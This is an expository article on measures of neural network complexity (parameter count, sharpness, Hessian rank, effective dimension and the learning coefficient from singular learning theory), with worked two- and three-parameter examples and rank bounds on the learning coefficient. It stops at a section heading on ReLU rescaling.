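# Flatness, Hessian rank, effective dimension and the learning coefficient as measures of neural network complexity

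## Five measures of complexity and what they are meant to explain

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. A complexity measure is a number meant to reflect how much of this adjustability matters for what the trained network computes. The simplest measure is the number of parameters. Four others come from the geometry of training: the sharpness of the solution, the rank of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the error), the effective dimension, and the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold.

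Neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples and still do well on new data. Textbook statistics, which ties complexity to the parameter count, implies that they should do badly, because a model with more parameters than data points can usually fit the data exactly, including the noise. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) point out in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* that the parameter count can greatly overstate a model's flexibility. For example, a model that predicts with the sum of its parameters can have a million of them and be only as flexible as a model with one. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) note in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that engineers can delete many of a trained network's parameters (pruning), or train a smaller network to copy a larger one's outputs (distillation), and keep much of the performance. The information in a trained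 network is therefore to some degree independent of the number of parameters that store it.

The measures are meant to explain two facts. One is that the generalization gap, the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data, stays small. The other is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to reach simple solutions among the many that fit the data. A measure can help explain one of these facts without explaining the other. If a trained network scores low on some measure, and networks with low scores generalize, this would account for the network's small gap but not for why training reached that solution rather than a complicated one with the same training loss. Conversely, a proof that training favours low scores has no consequence for new data unless networks with low scores tend to compute the kind of function that the data follow.

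### Loss landscapes and singular models

We write w for the list of all d parameters. The loss is an average error. In this section it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The training loss L_n(w) averages over the n training examples, and the population loss L(w) averages over the true distribution the examples come from. The loss landscape is the surface formed by the loss over all settings of w, and training moves downhill on it towards a minimum.

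At a minimum w* the slope is zero, so the nearby shape depends first of all on the second derivatives. In suitably rotated axes, a small displacement u changes the loss by

L(w* + u) − L(w*) ≈ ½ (h₁u₁² + … + h_d u_d²),

where the h_i are the eigenvalues of the Hessian H. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one axis. A large one means a steep wall, and a zero means that the loss does not rise to second order in that direction. A minimum with at least one zero eigenvalue is degenerate. It is easy to read a zero eigenvalue as "the loss is constant this way", but that does not follow: the function u⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum and still rises.

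Neural networks normally have degenerate minima, and statisticians call models of this type singular. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameter settings always give different probability distributions and if the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the model's distribution responds to small changes in the parameters, is positive definite everywhere. Every other model is singular. For example, a small network with output a·tanh(bx) computes the zero function whenever a = 0 or b = 0. These settings form a cross in the (a, b) plane, and the crossing point is a singularity in the geometric sense, a place where the set has no single well-defined tangent. Watanabe observes that any model with hierarchical layers or hidden variables is singular in general. When such a model can reproduce the true distribution,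 the Hessian of the population loss at a minimum equals the Fisher information matrix, so a direction that leaves the distribution unchanged appears as a zero eigenvalue.

### Counting parameters and measuring curvature

The parameter count enters the theory through Bayesian model comparison. A Bayesian starts from a prior, a probability density φ(w) over parameter settings, and multiplies it by the probability that each setting gives to the data; after normalization this is the posterior. The total before normalization is the marginal likelihood, and its negative logarithm is the free energy:

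F_n = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

A low free energy means that the model as a whole, averaged over its prior, accounts well for the data. In 1978 Gideon Schwarz derived a large-sample approximation for regular models, the Bayesian information criterion:

F_n ≈ nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n,

where ŵ is the best-fitting setting. The first term is the misfit and the second is a price of ½ log n per parameter. The price has a simple interpretation. A sample of n examples fixes a parameter to a precision of about 1/√n, and writing down a number to that precision takes about log √n = ½ log n units of information. The same price appears in the theory of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978 and which takes the shortest description of the data as their best explanation. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, work out the complexity of the one-parameter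 model of a coin toss and find it within a constant of ½ log n. The measure of complexity that comes out of all this is d/2.

Sharpness also has its roots in description length. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays approximately constant. Weights in such a region can be specified with few digits, so their description is short, and on the description-length view a short description goes with little overfitting. Later work mostly expresses sharpness through the Hessian, in one of three ways. The trace, h₁ + … + h_d, gives the average effect of noise, since Gaussian noise of variance σ² on every parameter raises the loss by about ½σ² times the trace. Lau and colleagues derive this from the standard flatness measure in PAC-Bayes theory, a body of theorems that bound the loss of randomized predictors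 on new data. The largest eigenvalue gives the worst case, since a step of length ρ raises the loss by at most about ½ρ² times that eigenvalue. The log determinant, log h₁ + … + log h_d, measures the volume of the low-loss region, as the next subsection shows.

The Hessian rank r is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. It counts only directions with curvature, on the reasoning that a parameter combination should not count towards complexity if it can change without raising the loss. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023), in *You’re Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, accept the rank as a lower bound on complexity but reject it as a full measure because it depends only on second derivatives. In practice, most of the small eigenvalues of a computed Hessian are not exactly zero, so reporting a rank requires choosing a threshold below which they are treated as zero.

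The effective dimension replaces the threshold with a gradual cutoff α:

effective dimension = h₁/(h₁ + α) + … + h_d/(h_d + α).

Each eigenvalue adds nearly 1 to the sum if it is far above α and nearly 0 if it is far below. The formula comes from asking how many parameters the data have determined. For a linear model, whose loss is exactly quadratic, suppose the prior is Gaussian with precision τ (the reciprocal of the variance) in every direction. After n examples, the variance along axis i has dropped from 1/τ to 1/(nh_i + τ). The fraction lost is nh_i/(nh_i + τ), which equals h_i/(h_i + α) with α = τ/n. Each term in the sum is therefore the fraction of the initial uncertainty about one direction that the data removed. Maddox and colleagues prove that when a linear model has d parameters and n < d examples, the posterior variance equals the prior variance in d − n directions, so the data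 have determined nothing about those directions.

The idea predates its use on deep networks. Maddox and colleagues trace it to Cleveland's 1979 work on splines and to Gull, who in 1989 was the first to use it in a Bayesian setting, for image reconstruction. In *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), MacKay used the effective number of parameters determined by the data to interpret how Bayesian inference sets noise levels and regularization strengths, and credited the framework to Gull and Skilling. In *The Effective Number of Parameters* (1991), Moody connected the idea to prediction with a formula relating expected test error to expected training error. The formula uses the sample size, the noise variance and an effective number of parameters that changes with the strength of regularization.

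### The Laplace approximation and where it fails

The parameter count and the log determinant are two pieces of one formula. For large n the factor exp(−nL_n(w)) in the free energy is negligible except close to the best-fitting setting ŵ. Laplace's method replaces the loss there with its quadratic approximation and treats the prior as constant, which leaves a Gaussian integral:

∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ exp(−nL_n(ŵ)) φ(ŵ) (2π/n)^(d/2) (det H)^(−1/2).

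The negative logarithm of this is

F_n ≈ nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H + constant.

Only the first two terms grow with n, and together they are Schwarz's criterion. When two minima of the same network are compared, d is the same for both, so (d/2) log n cancels. If the two also fit the data equally well, their free energies differ mainly in the log determinant, and the minimum with the smaller determinant has the lower free energy. This is the argument for flatness in regular models. A flat minimum holds more posterior probability because more of the surrounding parameters fit the data about as well.

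The derivation fails at a degenerate minimum. The Gaussian integral is a product of one factor per direction, √(2π/(nh_i)), which grows without limit as h_i approaches zero. If even one eigenvalue is zero, the determinant is zero, its logarithm is undefined, and the approximate free energy diverges to minus infinity. The true integral is finite, since it averages a bounded function over a prior that integrates to one.

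A common fix is to add a small constant δ to every eigenvalue. Each zero eigenvalue then contributes ½ log δ, so the result depends on the choice of δ. Moving δ from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ lowers the free energy by about 3.5 units per zero eigenvalue, or about 3.5 million units for a network with a million zero eigenvalues. Hoogland and van Wingerden report that most eigenvalues are often zero in practice, and they object to the fix because, where the second-order terms vanish, the volume depends on the first nonzero higher-order terms. Lau and colleagues concede that the Laplace formula still holds under a very mild kind of degeneracy, but not in the general case.

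We can find the correct replacement for the bad factor by doing the one-dimensional integral exactly. If the loss rises as u⁴, the integral of exp(−nu⁴) over u is a constant times n^(−1/4), so this direction adds ¼ log n to the free energy, half as much as an ordinary parameter. If the loss does not change along u, the integral has no factor of n, so the direction adds no log n term. When directions interact, as a and b do in the tanh network, we can no longer calculate each direction's contribution separately, and we need a more general definition.

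### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe supplied that definition in work published from 1999 onwards, notably a paper of 2001 and a book of 2009, under the name singular learning theory. It starts from a volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameters whose population loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, the positive integer m is the multiplicity, and c is a constant. If only parameters in a small ball around one minimum w* are counted, the exponent is the local learning coefficient of that minimum. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance ε decreases, so a comparatively large set of nearly optimal parameters remains. Lau and colleagues express this in bits. When m = 1, halving an already small ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so locating the smaller region takes λ additional bits.

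In a regular model, the region where the loss is within ε of its minimum is an ellipsoid with half-axes √(2ε/h_i). Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2)/√(det H), so m = 1 and the curvature affects only the constant c. The volume law therefore contains both older measures, with the parameter count in the exponent and the log determinant in the constant. In a singular model, the exponent also varies. It depends on the data distribution as well as the architecture, and it is a rational number no greater than d/2 if the prior density is positive at the minimum.

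Theoretical work can use an equivalent algebraic definition, which Watanabe (2022) reviews in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees new coordinates in which the excess loss is locally a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)⋯u_d^(2k_d), and the volume element has a factor |u₁^(q₁)⋯u_d^(q_d)|. The learning coefficient is the smallest value of (q_i + 1)/(2k_i) over all coordinates and all local patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that share this value. An ordinary quadratic direction has k = 1 and q = 0, which gives the expected ½.

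The volume law leads directly to a free energy that holds for singular models. Parameters whose excess loss is much larger than 1/n have an exponentially small weight in the integral, so the integral is roughly V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Taking the negative logarithm and restoring the misfit term gives

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term,

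where w₀ minimizes the population loss. The short form is nL + λ log n: Schwarz's criterion with λ in place of d/2. This sketch glosses over the difference between training loss and population loss, and controlling that difference near a singularity is the hard part of Watanabe's proof. The theorem assumes that the loss is an analytic function, that the parameters lie in a bounded region, and that a condition on the variance of the log likelihood holds. The last condition is automatic if the model is regular or can represent the truth exactly. For networks trained on real data, Lau and colleagues consider it unclear whether it is reasonable.

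### What the free energy implies for prediction and for simplicity

A statement about new data follows in one step. Let the Bayesian predict by averaging the model's predictions over the posterior. The expected loss on the next example is then exactly the increase in expected free energy from n examples to n + 1. The increase in λ log n is about λ/n, and therefore

expected loss on new data ≈ L(w₀) + λ/n.

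The literature usually calls the excess λ/n the Bayesian generalization error. For a million parameters and 50,000 examples, the formula for regular models gives an excess of d/(2n) = 10 nats per example. Guessing uniformly among ten classes has a loss of only log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, so the formula is useless there. 50,000 examples are also far too few for a regular model of that size to be near its large-sample limit. For λ/n to be 0.1 nats, λ would have to be 5,000, which is one hundredth of d/2.

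The λ/n law describes how far the Bayesian predictor's expected test loss is above the best achievable loss, not the generalization gap. Watanabe's expansion for the same predictor's expected training loss is L(w₀) + (λ − 2ν)/n. Subtracting this from the expected test loss, L(w₀) + λ/n, gives an expected gap of 2ν/n, which does not contain λ. The singular fluctuation ν reflects how much the log probabilities of the data vary across the posterior. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, ν and λ both equal d/2, so the distinction has no practical effect. In singular models they can differ, so a small λ does not guarantee a small gap.

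The law also concerns averages over the posterior, whereas practitioners train a single network. For the single best-fitting parameter setting, Watanabe gives a different excess, which depends on the largest value of a random fluctuation over the whole set of optimal parameters. He concludes that in singular models, using this parameter setting predicts worse than Bayesian averaging. Lau and colleagues expect the learning coefficient to be useful outside the Bayesian setting but say its connection with generalization there is unknown.

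The learning coefficient λ addresses simplicity bias more directly, again for Bayesian learning. Between two regions of parameter space, the posterior concentrates on the one with the smaller nL + λ log n. It therefore favours low λ, and this preference weakens relative to fit only as data accumulate. If one region has a loss 0.01 higher than the other but a learning coefficient 50 lower, it holds more of the posterior until n reaches about 54,500, after which the other region's better fit outweighs its higher λ.

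Skalse, a critic of singular learning theory, has objected that explaining simplicity bias by a bias towards low λ is circular, and Lau and colleagues agree that it is circular if nothing more is added. They illustrate this with the one-parameter model w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where w is between 0 and 1, f₁ is a simple function such as the identity, and f₂ is a complicated one such as a random lookup table. If the true function is f₂, the minimum is at w = 0, where the squared error grows as w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. If the true function is f₁, the minimum is at w = 1, where the error grows quadratically and λ is ½, so the lookup table has the lower learning coefficient. λ measures how finely one must tune this particular model to obtain a function, and linking that to simplicity in any wider sense requires a separate argument about how real networks encode functions. Lau and colleagues conjecture that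 such an argument may exist for neural networks, whose weights resemble source code more than tuning constants.

### One scale for the measures

Since λ replaces d/2 in the free energy, d, r and the effective dimension must each be halved to be comparable with λ. For the effective dimension, this factor follows from the free energy itself. With a quadratic loss and a Gaussian prior centred on the minimum, the complexity part of the free energy is exactly ½ Σ log(1 + nh_i/τ), and its slope against log n is half the effective dimension with α = τ/n. Half the effective dimension is therefore the finite-n counterpart of λ. As n grows, α shrinks and half the effective dimension rises towards r/2. The sharpness measures are not comparable with these quantities, because the trace and the largest eigenvalue measure curvature instead of counting dimensions, and the log determinant belongs to the constant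 term of the free energy.

Two invented losses with four parameters show how the measures differ. Loss A is ½(100u₁² + u₂² + 0.01u₃²), which does not depend on u₄, and loss B adds u₄⁴ to it. Learning coefficients add when a loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, so the learning coefficient λ is 3 × ½ = 1.5 for A and 3 × ½ + ¼ = 1.75 for B.

| Measure | Loss A | Loss B |
|---|---|---|
| d/2 | 2 | 2 |
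| Trace | 101.01 | 101.01 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 100 |
| Log determinant | undefined | undefined |
| r/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Half the effective dimension, α = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Half the effective dimension, α = 0.001 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| λ | 1.5 | 1.75 |

Both losses have the same Hessian at the minimum, so no measure that uses only the Hessian can distinguish them. The parameter count is the same at every minimum of a given network, whatever the data. The trace and the largest eigenvalue come almost entirely from u₁ and would barely change without u₂ and u₃. The rank does not depend on the size of the nonzero eigenvalues. The effective dimension does depend on their size, but its value nearly doubles between the two cutoffs in the table. Like the sharpness measures, it also changes when one rewrites the same network in rescaled parameters.

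The learning coefficient λ needs no cutoff and doesn't depend on coordinates, but it is defined in the limit as ε goes to zero. Suppose the curvature along u₃ were 10⁻⁹ instead of 0.01. Then u₃ would still contribute a full 1/2 to λ, because for small enough ε the loss rises quadratically in that direction. With 50,000 examples, though, moving u₃ by a whole unit would change the total training loss by about 0.00003, far too little for the data to determine the parameter. At either cutoff, u₃ would contribute practically zero to the effective dimension, which is the better description at that sample size.

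## Losses with one to three parameters

Losses A and B are sums of terms in separate parameters. Neural networks also multiply parameters together, which creates shapes that such sums cannot. Six losses in two parameters, x and y, cover the main cases: x² + y², 100x² + y², x² (with y free), x² + y⁴, x²y² and x²y⁴. Each has its minimum value, zero, at the origin, where all the measures are easy to compute by hand.

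The two products, x²y² and x²y⁴, are losses of small linear networks. A network that multiplies its input by x and then by y outputs xy times the input. If the correct output is always zero and the inputs have a mean square of 1, the mean squared error is x²y². If a third layer reuses the weight y, the error becomes x²y⁴.

### Computing λ from areas

The learning coefficient λ describes how V(ε), the area of the region where the loss is at most ε, shrinks as ε decreases. Here x and y each run from −1 to 1, so the whole square has area 4 and V(ε) is always finite.

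For x² + y², the low-loss region is a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. For 100x² + y², the region is an ellipse with half-axes √ε/10 and √ε. Its area, πε/10, is ten times smaller at every tolerance, but the exponent of ε is still 1, so λ is still 1. For x² alone, the region is a strip of width 2√ε and length 2. Its area is 4√ε, so λ = ½.

For the loss x² + y⁴, substituting x = ε^(1/2) s and y = ε^(1/4) t turns the condition x² + y⁴ ≤ ε into s² + t⁴ ≤ 1, which does not depend on ε. This new region has area about 3.5, so the original region has area about 3.5 · ε^(1/2) · ε^(1/4) = 3.5 ε^(3/4), and λ = ¾.

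For x²y² the region |xy| ≤ √ε is a cross whose four arms get thinner away from the centre. In the quadrant where x and y are positive, y can take any value up to 1 if x is below √ε, and any value up to √ε/x otherwise. Adding the four quadrants gives

V(ε) = 4 [√ε + ∫ (√ε/x) dx from √ε to 1] = 4√ε + 2√ε (−log ε).

As ε goes to zero, the second term dominates, so λ = ½ and the multiplicity m is 2. The logarithm comes from the arms, where each stretch from x to 2x has the same area because doubling x doubles the stretch's length and halves its width. The number of these stretches between √ε and 1 grows in proportion to −log ε.

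For x²y⁴ the same calculation, with x and y in exchanged roles, gives

V(ε) = 4 [ε^(1/4) + ∫ (√ε/y²) dy from ε^(1/4) to 1] = 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2),

so λ = ¼ and m = 1.

Another definition of λ provides a check. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, integrate the excess loss raised to a power s and treat the result as a function of s. This function becomes infinite at certain negative values of s, called its poles. The pole closest to zero is at −λ, and its order is m. Over the positive quadrant of the square, the integral for x²y² is 1/(2s + 1)², with a double pole at −½. For x²y⁴ it is 1/((2s + 1)(4s + 1)), with simple poles at −¼ and −½. Both ¼ and ½ appear as exponents in the area formula for x²y⁴. *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets* (2026) examines how far one can recover the poles from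 the volume in general.

With two parameters, λ can also be found from a drawing. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) reviews the method, which goes back to Varchenko in 1976. Each term xᵃyᵇ of the loss becomes a point (a, b), and the drawing shows the convex hull of these points together with everything above and to the right of each. If the diagonal a = b meets the boundary of the hull at (D, D), then λ = 1/D. For x² + y⁴, the boundary runs from (2, 0) to (0, 4), so D = 4/3 and λ = ¾. For x²y⁴, D = 4 and λ = ¼.

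This rule can give the wrong λ in unsuitable coordinates. The loss (x − y)² expands to x² − 2xy + y². Here D = 1, so the rule gives λ = 1. But with u = x − y as a coordinate, the loss is u², and the correct value is λ = ½. Varchenko's method changes coordinates until a test on the polygon rules out such cases, but for some losses it never stops. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues identify those losses and treat them separately, which gives an algorithm that finishes for every polynomial in two variables.

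The table gives the measures at the origin. The parameter count contributes d/2 = 1 in every row.

| Loss | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Log determinant | r/2 | Half the effective dimension, α = 1 | Half the effective dimension, α = 0.001 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 4 | 2 | 1.39 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 100x² + y² | 202 | 200 | 5.99 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
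| x² | 2 | 2 | undefined | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x² + y⁴ | 2 | 2 | undefined | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| x²y² | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| x²y⁴ | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

### Losses that share a Hessian

In the table, x² and x² + y⁴ have identical Hessians but different learning coefficients, as do x²y² and x²y⁴. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the low-loss area is 0.04 for x², 0.0035 for x² + y⁴, 0.22 for x²y² and 0.76 for x²y⁴. In each pair, the ratio of the larger area to the smaller grows as the tolerance shrinks. The losses x² + y² and 100x² + y² have very different sharpness, but their areas differ by the same factor of ten at every tolerance.

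Lau and colleagues illustrate volume scaling by comparing x² + y² with x²y⁴, the two losses in the table that differ most. The area where the loss is below 0.0001 is about 2,400 times as large for x²y⁴ as for x² + y².

According to a comment under the forum post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, the one-parameter loss w^(2k) has λ = 1/(2k), although its second derivative at the minimum is zero for every k above 1. Such losses can arise when layers share weights. A chain of k linear layers that all use the weight w multiplies its input by wᵏ, so if the correct output is zero, the squared error is proportional to w^(2k), and adding layers lowers λ. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues find that λ can also fall as layers are added in some two-parameter networks with repeated weights and powers as activation functions.

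The Hessian can also change while λ stays the same. The minima of x²y² form a cross, and every point on it has λ = ½. At a point (a, 0) on one arm, the Hessian has eigenvalues 2a² and 0. As a goes to zero, the trace falls smoothly to zero, while the rank stays at 1 until it drops to 0 at the centre. By either measure, the centre is the simplest point on the cross. The volume near the centre is larger only by a logarithmic factor, which affects m but not λ.

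### When half the rank equals λ

Suppose the minima near a point form a smooth surface, with no crossings or corners, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction that leaves the surface. Then λ = r/2 and m = 1. In coordinates that follow the surface, the excess loss is a sum of r squares and does not depend on the other d − r coordinates, so the volume is proportional to ε^(r/2). Half the effective dimension also agrees with λ if the cutoff α is small enough.

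Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe two ways the agreement can fail. The loss may be quartic in some direction, as in x² + y⁴, or lines of minima may cross, as in x²y².

The set of minima can be curved. For example, the minima of (x² + y² − 1)² form the unit circle. The region with loss at most ε is a ring of area 2π√ε for every ε up to 1, so λ = ½. The Hessian at the point (1, 0) has eigenvalues 8 and 0, so its rank r is 1 and r/2 is also ½.

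This example also shows that one cannot find λ by checking how the loss rises along the zero eigenvectors. At (1, 0) the zero eigenvector is parallel to the y axis, and the loss along the line x = 1 is (1 + y² − 1)² = y⁴. The loss x² + y⁴ has the same rank and the same quartic rise along its zero eigenvector, but its λ is ¾. In the circle example, the loss rises along the line only because the line leaves the circle, where the loss is zero everywhere.

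### Bounds on λ from the rank

When the condition for agreement fails, the rank still limits λ from both sides:

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

Here λ is the local learning coefficient at a minimum and r is the Hessian rank at the same point. The proof of the lower bound uses the splitting lemma, a standard result about smooth functions. It provides coordinates near the minimum, r of them in a list u and d − r in a list v, in which

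excess loss = |u|² + R(v).

The function R is never negative, and its value, slope and second derivatives are all zero at the minimum.

The construction first rotates the axes so that u holds the directions with positive curvature and v those with zero curvature. For each small fixed v, the loss as a function of u has a single nearby minimum, because it curves upward in every u direction. These minima form the floor of a valley, which may bend. Shifting u by an amount that depends on v straightens the valley and puts its floor at u = 0. The rise from the floor is then a quadratic form in u whose coefficients vary smoothly with position, and a further rescaling of u turns it into |u|². The remaining term, R(v), is the height of the valley floor, which is zero for the circle and y⁴ for x² + y⁴.

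Near the minimum, this change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by factors that stay between two positive constants, so it leaves the exponent λ unchanged. Since R cannot be negative, any point with excess loss below ε satisfies |u|² < ε. The low-loss set therefore lies inside a cylinder of volume proportional to ε^(r/2). Its volume shrinks at least that fast as ε decreases, so λ ≥ r/2 whatever the higher-order terms are.

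Muta and Imaizumi give a full proof assuming that the loss is analytic. This assumption excludes many networks with ReLU activations. They also check the bound on small networks and use it to derive a generalization bound. They credit the idea to a sketch in earlier work by George Wang and colleagues. A reader's comment under Bushnaq's forum post *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* (2024) outlines the same argument and adds that λ is exactly r/2 plus the learning coefficient of R, because u and v appear in separate terms.

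The upper bound is Bushnaq's own claim, and its proof in that forum post has not been reviewed. Bushnaq could not find the bound in the literature and asked readers to report any problems. The proof fits a box inside the low-loss set, with side lengths proportional to ε^(1/2) for each coordinate in u and ε^(1/4) for each coordinate in v. Inside this box, |u|² and R(v) are both at most a constant times ε. This holds for R(v) because its expansion begins at fourth order or later, since a leading cubic term would be negative on one side of the minimum. The volume of the box is proportional to ε^(r/2 + (d−r)/4). The low-loss set contains the box, up to a constant factor in ε, so its volume cannot shrink faster than the box's, and λ is at most that exponent.

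The post itself uses the Hessian's eigenvectors as coordinates and the Bayesian integral instead of a volume. The expansion can then also contain mixed terms uv², but these have size ε^(1/2) · ε^(1/2) = ε at the edge of the box and do not affect the result. An earlier version of the post allowed for cubic terms in v and had (d − r)/3 instead of (d − r)/4, until Dmitry Vaintrob pointed out the improvement.

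All six losses in the table satisfy both bounds. x² + y² and 100x² + y² have full rank, and both bounds equal 1. With rank 1, the bounds are ½ and ¾; x² attains the lower bound and x² + y⁴ the upper. With rank 0, they are 0 and ½; x²y² attains the upper bound, and x²y⁴ has a learning coefficient of ¼, between the two. Therefore, neither bound can be improved using only r and d.

The effective dimension fits into the same order. Each of its terms is below 1, so, as Muta and Imaizumi note, it never exceeds the rank. Altogether,

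half the effective dimension ≤ r/2 ≤ λ ≤ (d + r)/4 ≤ d/2,

where (d + r)/4 is the upper bound in a shorter form. Bushnaq recommends the bounds as a way to estimate λ with standard linear algebra, particularly when the Hessian has few zero eigenvalues. With many, they say little. For a million parameters and a Hessian of rank 1,000, they place λ somewhere between 500 and 250,250. Information about higher derivatives would help. For example, if R begins at sixth order, the box can have sides ε^(1/6) in the v directions, and the upper bound falls to r/2 + (d − r)/6.

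The rank and the learning coefficient can also vary between minima of the same loss. The loss x²y⁴ behaves like x² near (0, 1), where r = 1 and λ = ½, and like y⁴ near (1, 0), where r = 0 and λ = ¼. The learning coefficient of the whole square is the smallest local value, ¼. Using the rank at (0, 1) in the lower bound for the whole square would wrongly give λ ≥ ½. For a region with many minima, the lower bound requires the smallest rank among them.

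### Opposite rankings

The bounds are far enough apart that the rank and the learning coefficient λ can put two solutions in opposite order. In three parameters, the loss x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ has rank 0 and λ = 3 × ¼ = ¾, while the loss x², with y and z free, has rank 1 and λ = ½. The quartic minimum is simpler by rank, trace, largest eigenvalue and effective dimension at any cutoff, but more complex by λ.

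The volumes agree with λ. In a cube with sides from −1 to 1, the low-loss volume is about 6.5 ε^(3/4) for the quartic loss and 8 ε^(1/2) for x². At ε = 0.0001 these are 0.0065 and 0.08, so a point chosen at random in the cube is about twelve times as likely to have low loss under x² as under the quartic loss. Although x² has the sharper minimum, its low-loss region is larger because two parameters are completely free. No parameter is free in the quartic loss, but the Hessian does not show this.

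A minimum of lower rank can have a larger λ than one of higher rank only when there are at least three parameters. With two parameters, the bounds give λ ≤ ½ at rank 0 and λ ≥ ½ at rank 1, so the two can tie, as x⁴ + y⁴ and x² do, but the rank-0 minimum cannot have the larger λ. In general, a minimum of rank r₁ can have a larger λ than one of higher rank r₂ only if r₁ + d > 2r₂. This is a weak restriction for a network in which most Hessian eigenvalues are zero.

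### Measuring at a finite tolerance

Both the rank and λ describe the limit of zero tolerance, but any measurement on a real network uses a finite tolerance. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a one-parameter loss that has a weak quadratic term and a strong quartic one, such as δx² + x⁴ with δ = 0.0001. Close enough to the minimum, the quadratic term dominates, so the rank is 1 and the true λ is ½. Further out, the loss is approximately x⁴.

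Bushnaq and colleagues omit the limit from the definition and use the exponent at a particular tolerance, the slope of log V(ε) against log ε, which they write λ(ε). For this loss it has an exact formula. If x is the positive point at which the loss equals ε, then

λ(ε) = ½ (δ + x²)/(δ + 2x²).

This equals ½ when x² is much smaller than δ and ¼ when x² is much larger. The change happens around x² = δ, where the loss is 2δ², or 0.00000002.

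With n examples, the relevant tolerance is about 1/n, as in the free energy, so the table uses ε = 1/n. It compares λ(ε) with half the effective dimension, which is computed from the Hessian eigenvalue 2δ with the cutoff α = 1/n, corresponding to a Gaussian prior of precision 1.

| Tolerance ε | Sample size | λ(ε) | Half the effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.250 | 0.010 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.251 | 0.333 |
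| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 0.262 | 0.498 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million | 0.362 | 0.500 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 billion | 0.495 | 0.500 |

At a tolerance of 0.0001, the volume scales almost exactly as it would without the quadratic term, and the true λ of ½ can be seen only with more than about 100 million examples. The lower bound r/2 ≤ λ holds in the limit but not at this tolerance, where λ(ε) is only half of r/2. An estimate of λ below half the computed rank is therefore not evidence against the theorem.

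The effective dimension has a cutoff for finite data, but for this loss it can be too low or too high. With 100 examples it is close to zero, because the Hessian does not reflect the quartic term, which already confines x. With a million examples it is close to ½, as if the quadratic term confined x. But the low-loss region then extends only to |x| = 0.031, where the quadratic term supplies less than a tenth of the loss. The effective dimension describes finite samples well when the loss is quadratic throughout the low-loss region.

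Crossings cause an error that shrinks more slowly as the tolerance decreases. For x²y², the area formula gives λ(ε) = ½ − 1/(2 − log ε), which is 0.41 at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and 0.45 at 10⁻⁸. Getting within 0.01 of the true value of ½ would require a tolerance of about 10⁻⁴³. The error comes entirely from the logarithm in the volume law, since no eigenvalue is small here. Over a limited range of tolerances, the logarithm can easily be mistaken for a lower exponent.

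Bushnaq and colleagues prefer a finite tolerance for studying trained networks because they regard a trained network as an algorithm plus noise left over from incomplete training. They want to treat networks that differ only by this noise as the same. They also replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, the average squared distance between a network's outputs and those of the trained network on the training inputs. This loss has its minimum at the trained parameters even if training stopped early, and it distinguishes between functions that have the same average error. They call twice λ(ε) for this loss the effective parameter count.

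In a related approach, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the local volume itself. It can measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two networks assign to outputs, so it too applies away from a minimum. Both approaches require choosing a tolerance, which Bushnaq and colleagues call an open problem. They suggest choosing it to suit the question being studied. When comparing networks trained on one task from different random starts, for instance, the variation among those networks is a reasonable scale.

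## A ReLU network with rescaled layers

Infinitely many parameter settings of a ReLU network compute the same function, but the curvature of the loss differs between them. A ReLU unit outputs a positive input unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one, so multiplying its input by a positive number a multiplies its output by a. If we multiply one layer's weights and biases by a and divide the next layer's weights by a, the network still computes the same function.

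In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this symmetry to argue against flatness as an explanation of generalization. Two parameter settings that compute the same function have the same loss on new data. If one can be made far sharper than the other, sharpness alone does not determine how well a network generalizes.

### One function, many curvatures

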